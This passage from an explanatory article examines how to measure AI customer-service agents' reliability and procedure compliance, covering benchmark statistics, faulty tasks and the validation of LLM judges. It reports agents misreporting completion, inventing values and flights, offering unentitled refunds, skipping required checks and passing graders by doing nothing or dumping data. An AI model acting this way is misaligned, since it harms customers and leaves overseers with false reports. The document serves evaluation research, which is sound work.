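The shop can't tell from a low adherence score which step to fix, so it also needs a rate for each step. The denominator should be the number of runs in which the step was due. Suppose 20 of the 100 orders were ineligible, so confirmation was due in 80 runs, and the agent obtained it in 60. The rate per opportunity is 60/80, or 75%. Counting the 20 ineligible orders as successes would raise it to 80%, and the shop could then improve the score by adding ineligible orders to the test.

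Sierra reports a related measure, the recall of expected actions, but points out that it ignores extra actions and that a single missing action may make the whole task fail.

High rates for single steps can still produce a mediocre process. If a procedure has seven steps, and the agent completes each with a probability of 98% independently of the others, it completes all seven in

0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87

or about 87% of runs. At the same rate, a task with 33 required calls would succeed only about half the time. To complete all seven steps in 95% of runs, the agent would need about 99.3% on each.

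Errors are often not independent. An agent that opens the wrong order may get every later step wrong in the same run. If all the errors fell in the same runs, the agent would complete the procedure in 98% of runs. If every error fell in a different run, it would do so in 86%. Both cases produce the same step rates, so the shop should count fully compliant runs directly.

The shop may also want to weight errors by severity. Rabanser and colleagues give the worst violation in each run a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high), and calculate

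safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average weight in those runs)

Suppose the worst violation was low in 20 of the 35 non-compliant runs, medium in 10 and high in 5. The weights add up to 15, so the average is 15/35 and the score is 1 − 0.35 × 15/35 = 0.85. An agent with 60 low violations and nothing worse would also score 0.85. Most shops would much prefer 60 clumsy notices to five refunds paid to strangers, so a report should give the number of serious violations next to the weighted score. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an average can hide a rare disaster.

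### What a limited number of runs can show

With 100 independent runs, an adherence of 65% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points at the 95% confidence level. The true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 74%, so a new version of the agent that scores 70% may be no better.

Repeating the same cases gives less information than this calculation assumes. If the shop runs 20 cases five times each, and every case always gives the same result, the 100 runs give no more information than 20 would. The shop needs both repeats and a range of cases, because more repeats show which cases have unpredictable results, while more cases give a better estimate for the process as a whole.

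Hundreds of runs without a failure are also only weak evidence that failures are very rare. If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 runs without a failure still allow a failure rate of almost 1%. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, so the shop would need about 3,000 such runs to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

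For a single step, n is the number of opportunities to perform it. If only one refund in ten involves a restocking fee, 300 runs contain about 30 chances to get the fee wrong. A perfect record on those 30 is compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5%. None of these limits applies to kinds of cases the test left out.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeated runs under identical conditions test only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues compared practices in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and identified four dimensions of reliability, which they measure with 12 metrics.

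| Dimension | Question | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way in repeated runs? | results, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | accuracy with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its success? | calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
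| Safety | How often and how badly does it break constraints? | share of runs without violations, severity of violations |

They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier audit had found free of errors, and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and work with files. Each model attempted each task five times. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data or made tools fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any constraints.

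Their measure of consistent results is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. This separates consistency from success: with enough runs, agent B from the earlier comparison would score 1 and agent A only 0.25. With five runs per task the scores are slightly flattering, because even an agent whose results were coin tosses would average 0.2.

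An agent can act consistently and still omit a required action. Rabanser and colleagues compare the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. The compliant kettle run has five tool calls and the shortcut run has the same calls without the eligibility check, so they differ by one edit in five and their similarity is 0.8. A run that makes all five calls but looks up the order before identifying the customer, which may be harmless, differs from the compliant run by two edits, so the similarity falls to 0.6. An agent that makes the same four calls every time, always skipping the check, gets a perfect score. A shop therefore needs to use this metric alongside checks of the log against the procedure.

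The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Over the two years, it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved steadily on both. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that more capable models aren't automatically more reliable.

The individual results support this conclusion better than the overall score does. Most models were already close to the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed, so the robustness part of the overall score had little room to rise. Outcome consistency can also fall as an agent improves. If its success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, the task's consistency score drops from 0.64 to 0. In the individual results, outcome consistency was low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in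 each run but in a different order. Rewording a request still lowered the accuracy of many models, although the newest were generally affected somewhat less.

The findings on confidence matter to a company that wants people to check only the doubtful cases. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate, has improved in recent models. But an agent that reports 80% confidence after every refund and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings still don't help anyone choose which refunds to check. That takes discrimination, the ability to give successful runs higher confidence than failed ones, which improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, selecting runs by confidence worked little better than choosing at random, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it worked modestly better.

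The newest models broke the fewest constraints, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. These results come from one scaffold per benchmark and a single LLM judge, so they may not carry over to other agents.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability should be measured separately, against the objection that it will follow from greater capability. They accept that an agent that never fails is also consistent, but no current agent has reached that point on realistic tasks. Until one does, two agents with equal accuracy can differ in which cases they fail and how badly. How much this matters depends on supervision. An agent that fails unpredictably in 10% of cases may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it issues refunds without review.

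### When tools fail

In fault injection, the harness deliberately causes tool failures to test how the agent reacts. Rabanser and colleagues gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, server error, rate limit or other common problem. Most models remained about as accurate as they were without faults.

In the published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so a 20% initial failure rate would produce an error visible to the agent in only about 2% of calls. If the code ran as printed, the test was easier than the 20% rate suggests, and many runs would have contained no visible fault. The accompanying text, however, describes the retries as the agent's own.

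*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher test and found very different results. It took 199 tasks from existing benchmarks and made the first tool call fail every time. The agent saw a message such as "Tool execution timed out" and had one more turn to make the correct call. Accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points on average across 21 models, mostly small open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 28 points. Larger models did not reliably do better; Qwen3-32B lost 38 points and Qwen3-8B lost 29.

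Many of these failures were omissions. Zhou and colleagues classified 808 failed runs by a model with three billion parameters. In 47% of them, the model made no second call and typically told the user to try again later. In the other 53%, it made a wrong call, usually to the same tool with slightly different arguments. They then trained a model of the same size on tasks with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but no failing tools. This model failed 702 runs and made no second call in 34% of them. Compared with the first model, it stopped without a second call about 140 fewer times, and made 106 more correct calls and about 34 more wrong ones. The training therefore made the model more likely to retry, and its retries were correct slightly more often (about 52% of the time, up from 47%).

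More persistence is not always better in a business process. Zhou and colleagues give full credit for repeating the correct call after any of their six errors, which is sensible for a lookup. But a refund request that timed out may still have reached the payment service, so an agent that immediately repeats it could pay the customer twice. It should check the refund's status first. After a permission error, the right response may be to stop and tell the customer. The kettle shop should therefore test faults in reads and writes separately, and count the refunds actually paid.

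Zhou and colleagues also tested faults that produce no error message. When they added a similar tool with an attractive name, such as one ending in "_Fast" or "_Budget", or gave the correct tool a misleading description, accuracy fell by about 40 points. Models often chose a tool because its name suggested efficiency, even when its description listed a higher cost. Typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than five points. An agent's reliability therefore depends partly on how clearly the company names and describes its tools.

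### Industrial procedures

Companies call a written procedure like the kettle shop's a standard operating procedure, or SOP. Amazon's SOP-Bench tests agents on such documents. (It is unrelated to SOPBench, the benchmark that compares agents with a working program.) *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 1,811 tasks from ten procedures, including aircraft inspection and patient registration. A language model wrote the procedures under human supervision, and the researchers made some harder by adding irrelevant details and redundant tools.

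Nandi and colleagues separate finishing a task from getting it right. If the agent marks n_c of n tasks as complete, and n_a of those have the correct result, then

n_a / n = (n_c / n) × (n_a / n_c)

The left side is the overall success rate, and the right side shows the completion rate and the success rate among completed tasks. Two agents, both built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced these results. One called tools directly, and the other alternated written reasoning with tool calls, a method known as ReAct.

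| Procedure and agent | Completed | Correct among completed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, direct calls | 70% | 35% | 27% |
| All ten, ReAct | 83% | 61% | 48% |
| Aircraft inspection, direct calls | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Aircraft inspection, ReAct | 97% | 89% | 87% |
| Patient registration, ReAct | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model is old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the table shows why a company shouldn't measure reliability by an agent's own record of completed cases. The direct-call agent marked every aircraft inspection as complete and got almost none of them right. The difference between the two agents on the same procedure also shows how much the scaffold affects the results.

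Calling the required tools was not enough either. In the procedure for reviewing flagged online content, the direct-call agent called all four required tools in 66.9% of tasks but got none of the tasks right. 79.3% of its tool calls failed, often because of wrong arguments. When a tool failed, the agent sometimes skipped the step or made up the missing value, such as a user's trust score between 0 and 100. A step rate based only on tool names would have given this agent a decent score, so the kettle shop should also check that each call had the right arguments and succeeded.

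Human experts' difficulty ratings didn't predict which procedures the agents would fail. The ratings' correlations with the success rates were 0.19 and 0.12, and neither was statistically significant. Ten procedures are too few to rule out a connection, but a company has little reason to assume that a procedure its staff find easy will be easy for an agent.

The newer version addresses one weakness of the first, its machine-written procedures. Bhattacharya, Asija and colleagues (2026) present more than 2,000 tasks based on procedures that human experts wrote for 12 business areas. According to Amazon's *SOP Bench*, AI still generated the tools and data, which people then validated. Expert-written procedures should be closer to the documents companies use, including the gaps that experienced employees fill from memory. A company would still have to test its own procedure, because success rates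 in the first version ranged from 0% to 87% depending on the procedure and the agent.

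## How far can the scores and graders be trusted?

An agent can fail because the task was faulty or pass because the grader missed a violation. Both errors happen often enough in published benchmarks to change how the scores should be interpreted.

### Faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues audited the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. They began with tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. Stronger agents should normally do better, so the reverse suggests a faulty task. From these cases they wrote a rubric, which two LLM judges (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) applied to failed runs. The judges decided whether the agent had followed the policy and the customer's wishes, and whether a fault in the task best explained the failure. Kirgis and colleagues then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the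 50.

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected actions conflict with the airline's policy | 9 | The expected solution cancels a basic-economy ticket that doesn't qualify for cancellation. |
| Ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer | 8 | The customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the instructions don't specify which one. |
| Errors in the database, tools or grading | 8 | The cabin-upgrade tool changes only the price. |

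In five of the nine policy conflicts, the task requires a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. An agent that follows the policy therefore fails the task for not cancelling.

Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 faulty tasks from the set of 50 and recalculated pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all of five runs, for 13 models. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% because the number of tasks halved while the number that agents passed consistently hardly changed, going from 10.4 to 10 on average. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the faulty tasks had hidden much of the agents' ability. Those tasks had almost always counted as failures, but the recalculation can't show how many repaired tasks the agents would pass.

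The audit's rubric also covered only failed runs, so it could not find tasks that agents pass too easily. A low success rate was one of the warning signs, so some excluded tasks may have been hard rather than faulty, although the hand check reduces that risk.

A second audit gives some idea of how far experts agree. A team at Amazon flagged 24 of the same 50 tasks (*SABER*, 2025), and Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own audit. The two audits agree on 41 tasks, 20 faulty and 21 sound. The LLM judges flagged more tasks than either team. The hand check confirmed 23 of the 35 tasks flagged by GPT-5 and 24 of the 33 flagged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such judges are useful for finding suspect tasks, but a person still has to make the final decision.

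Neither fault count applies to the current version of the benchmark, τ³-Bench, released in March 2026. For this version, Sierra corrected expected actions, resolved ambiguities and tightened the grading criteria, using Amazon's audit and corrections from Anthropic and others. Future AGI's *tau bench explained* reports more than 75 task fixes. Corrected answers should raise scores and stricter criteria may lower them, so scores on the old and new tasks aren't comparable.

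Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, provides better evidence of how repairing tasks affects results. Version 2.1 changed 28 tasks, including one whose instructions specified PostgreSQL but whose tests checked for output from a different database language. At least one agent has now solved each task in the new version, including several that none had solved before the changes.

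Repairing tasks also leaves a larger sample than excluding them. In a rerun of τ²-Bench using Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks for the Inspect framework, GPT-5 scored 58.0% on the airline tasks, compared with 62.5% on the public leaderboard. The rerun's standard error was 7.1 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the difference. With half as many tasks and the same success rate, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points.

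### Agents that pass by doing nothing

In some tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request and change nothing. The correct final database is then the same as the initial one, so an agent that never calls a tool passes the database comparison. If the task also requires no particular facts in the agent's messages, an agent that sends empty replies gets full marks.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o. Because the idle agent behaves the same way every time, its pass^5 on the airline tasks would also be 38%, almost twice the average of the 13 models in Kirgis and colleagues' audit. An agent that pasted the entire database into its reply would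 pass a further 2% of the airline tasks, because the grader only checks whether the required strings appear.

A single success rate is therefore a poor measure of what an agent can do. An idle agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, or 38%. An agent that scores 60% passes 30, which could be those 19 and 11 of the other 31, or none of the 19 and 30 of the other 31. The first agent would fail most of the tasks that require a change, while the second would make changes it should have refused. Reporting separate success rates for the two groups of tasks would distinguish these agents.

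Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes reporting suitable baselines, and the easiest one to run is an agent that does nothing. If it passes a task, the grader is missing a requirement. In the kettle shop, suppose a customer wants a refund on a kettle that arrived 40 days ago. The correct final state contains no refund, so an idle agent would pass if the grader checked only that state. The grader should also require log entries showing that the agent looked up the order and checked eligibility, and a message telling the customer that the shop won't refund the kettle.

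Requiring only the lookup would not be enough. In one of Cao and colleagues' runs, the only expected action was to look up a reservation that the agent should have refused to cancel. Mistral-Large-3 looked it up, then offered to cancel it and add a $100 certificate the customer wasn't entitled to. It also invented a replacement flight. The customer accepted the cancellation, but the conversation ended before the model could act, so the database stayed unchanged and the run passed.

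Process checks need the same baseline, because an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule about what must come before a refund. The kettle shop can add two more scripted agents. One follows the rules and should pass both the outcome and process checks. The other skips the eligibility check and the confirmation, and should pass the outcome checks but fail the process checks.

Replacing code with an LLM judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted empty replies on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". They applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found seven with faulty tasks, seven with faulty grading and none that met every reporting criterion. *MultiVerse* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, reports meeting 28 of the 33 checklist items that apply to it, more than each of five similar benchmarks.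 Its developers did the scoring themselves, so the five items it misses are more informative than the ranking.

### Errors by the simulated customer

When its instructions are ambiguous, the simulated customer has to improvise and may ask for something the task's author didn't intend. In one of the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues flagged, the customer confused the direction of a flight, and in another it cancelled a booking instead of asking for a certificate. An agent that does what such a customer asks can leave the database in the wrong state and fail the task. *SABER* reports similar gaps in the retail tasks, where some customers ask to pay with "the credit card" when they have several on file.

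The simulated customer can also end the conversation too soon. Cao and colleagues found that it sometimes confirmed an action and wrote the stop marker in the same message, leaving the agent no turn to act. This can turn a bad run into a pass. In one case, a customer wanted business class for three passengers at no more than $1,000 extra. Mistral quoted a total of $1,197, but that was the price for one passenger, and the real total was $3,591. The customer agreed and ended the conversation before Mistral could change the booking. Leaving the booking unchanged happened to be the correct result, so the run got full marks.

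If the task had required the confirmed action, the same fault would have caused an agent that did everything right to fail. Such an action isn't an omission, because the agent had no chance to take it, but a process check can still count it as one. Cao and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged two of GPT-5's successful airline runs, and both times it attributed to the agent something the simulation had done. The stop marker was also involved in four of the 14 Mistral runs in which the agent's words and actions didn't match.

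The finding that GPT-5 often fails to carry out actions the customer has confirmed calls for some caution, because a run can end before the agent has a turn to act. Cao and colleagues describe two unfinished bookings, for $186 and $771, in which GPT-5 had no turn left. A harness could avoid this by giving the agent one more turn whenever a stop marker arrives with a confirmation. For runs already logged, evaluators can use the stop reason and the last message to find the affected cases and set them aside.

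Reading a sample of runs can show whether the simulated user or the agent was at fault. *MultiVerse* includes tasks in which the agent needs information that only the user has. In 4,736 attempts by ten models, the user never replied. A review of 100 of these attempts, with two readings of each, found that the agent had not asked a substantive question in 99, so the agents were mostly responsible for the lack of replies.

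### What judge validation measures

An LLM judge can flag a clean run or miss a violation. Its precision is the share of flagged runs that contain a violation, and its recall is the share of violating runs that it flags.

Cao and colleagues mainly measured precision. Their judge, GPT-5, looked for broken rules and false statements. They read a random sample of 150 of its judgments and confirmed 134, or 89.3%. They also read all 131 successful airline runs in which it had found a violation and confirmed 124, with a precision of 93.8% to 95.2% depending on the agent's model.

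These 131 cases can't be used to measure missed violations, because they include only runs that the judge flagged. A judge that flagged one blatant violation and missed all the others would have a precision of 100%. Cao and colleagues did not review the unflagged successes in the airline tasks, which number about 165 going by the published success rates. Missed violations are a particular concern because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents. If it tends to overlook its own kinds of mistake, that could partly explain why it had the fewest false passes.

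Yu and colleagues did measure misses. An expert read 120 runs by GPT-5.4 mini in their regulated customer-service tasks and decided whether each followed the required process. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, separately graded the same runs.

| | Judge: passed | Judge: failed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: passed | 23 | 4 |
| Expert: failed | 10 | 83 |

The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the expert on 106 of the 120 runs (88.33%). A judge that failed every run would have agreed on 77.5%. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed a run, the expert agreed in 83 of 87 cases (95.40%), which is close to Cao and colleagues' figures. But when it passed a run, the expert agreed in only 23 of 33 cases (69.70%) and found a violation in the other ten.

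When a judge's miss rate is unmeasured, the true share of false passes could be much higher than the reported share. In Cao and colleagues' airline tasks, the 124 confirmed false passes are about 42% of all successes. If three in ten of the unflagged successes also contained a violation, the share would be about 59%. This isn't an estimate of the true rate, because the judges and tasks differ.

Yu and colleagues' figures may be too favourable. They used these 120 runs to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones. One expert supplied the labels, and one agent model produced all the runs. With only 33 passes in the sample, the 69.70% also has a wide margin of error, from about 53% to 83%.

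Precision also depends on how often agents comply. The expert passed only 27 of the 120 runs. Suppose the same judge, with the same error rates for compliant and non-compliant runs, graded a better agent that complied in 80 of 100 runs. It would pass about 68 of the 80 compliant runs and 2 of the 20 non-compliant runs, so 97% of its passes would be correct. But it would also fail about 12 compliant runs and 18 non-compliant runs, so only 60% of its fails would be correct. A company that improves its agent therefore has to validate the judge again.

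Comparing two judges cannot replace checking verdicts against human labels. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on 720 runs, 92.22% of the process verdicts stayed the same, but the change still raised GLM-5.1's share of runs that passed both the outcome and process checks from 21.67% to 28.33%. Part of the agreement is automatic, because the coded rules were identical and breaking one fails the run regardless of the judge. Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistake.

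### Judging single steps

A verdict on a whole run doesn't show a developer where it went wrong. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can judge each step. They collected 1,000 runs by five models on four benchmarks, including BFCL and τ²-Bench, and had people label all 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and helps complete the task, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Once the agent makes an error, later steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

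Two people labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could see labels from three language models while they worked, which may have raised their agreement. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84.06% of the steps.

The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps. It located the first error correctly, or recognised that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. By the published averages, people labelled roughly 63% of the steps as correct, so a judge that approved every step would match about 63% of the human labels, more than eight of the 20 models did.

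Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the best open model. Both approved too many steps and were least accurate on neutral ones, which they often labelled correct. Judges that lean towards approval will tend to miss violations. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't rely on a judge's approval of a step without first testing the judge.

The labels also can't mark omissions directly, because they apply only to steps the agent took. In one example from the benchmark, an agent accepts a user's claim without checking it, and the step that accepts the claim gets a −1. In the kettle shop's shortcut run, the two lookups would get +1 and the refund would get −1. The notice would probably get −1 too, because it depends on the refund. A judge could correctly identify the refund as the first error without identifying the missing eligibility check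 and confirmation.

### Who grades the grader?

If agents need checking because they are unreliable, then the LLM judges that read their logs need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that this could lead to an infinite regress. They reply that grading is easier than acting. A model that can't act coherently over thousands of steps may still be able to find a specific behaviour in a text it can read in full.

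The evidence supports this reply better for narrow questions than for broad ones. People confirmed about nine in ten of the specific errors that Cao and colleagues' judge reported. Fan and colleagues' best judge located the first error of any kind in only two thirds of runs. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and tasks, and the first figure measures only precision. It still suggests giving a judge as little as possible to decide.

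Deterministic checks should therefore come first, as in Vaghasiya and colleagues' Tool-Veritas, so that the judge is used only for what code can't check. Code can be wrong too, and in two of the airline tasks mismatched data types made the grader reject correct actions. But such an error is repeatable, so a scripted run can expose it and a developer can fix it permanently.

For the remaining questions, Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the judge with people on runs that nobody used to write or refine the rubric. They advise sampling equally from runs with and without the behaviour. Suppose the kettle shop's judge flags 100 of 1,000 runs, and people read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones.

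| | Runs | Violations in the sample | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 47 of 50 | 94 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 3 of 50 | 54 |

The judge's precision is 94%, but it caught only 94 of an estimated 148 violations, a recall of 64%. Even a small miss rate in the sample implies many missed violations because there are so many unflagged runs. The estimate of 54 missed violations is rough because it is based on only three misses in the sample, so the shop should spend most of any further reading time on unflagged runs.

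Published logs let outsiders check both the code and the judge. Yu and colleagues released their run logs and grading records, so other researchers can regrade the same runs. Kirgis and colleagues propose a public register of known faults for each benchmark. The changelog on the leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* is a small version of such a register. According to an entry from December 2025, the scaffold in which Kapoor and colleagues had found a data leak was removed because its worked examples included tasks from the test.

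People also disagree, so human audits can't make the scores certain. The two audits of the 50 airline tasks reached different verdicts on nine of them. Kirgis and colleagues list both audits' verdicts for each task, so anyone who doubts a score can read those nine tasks and decide.
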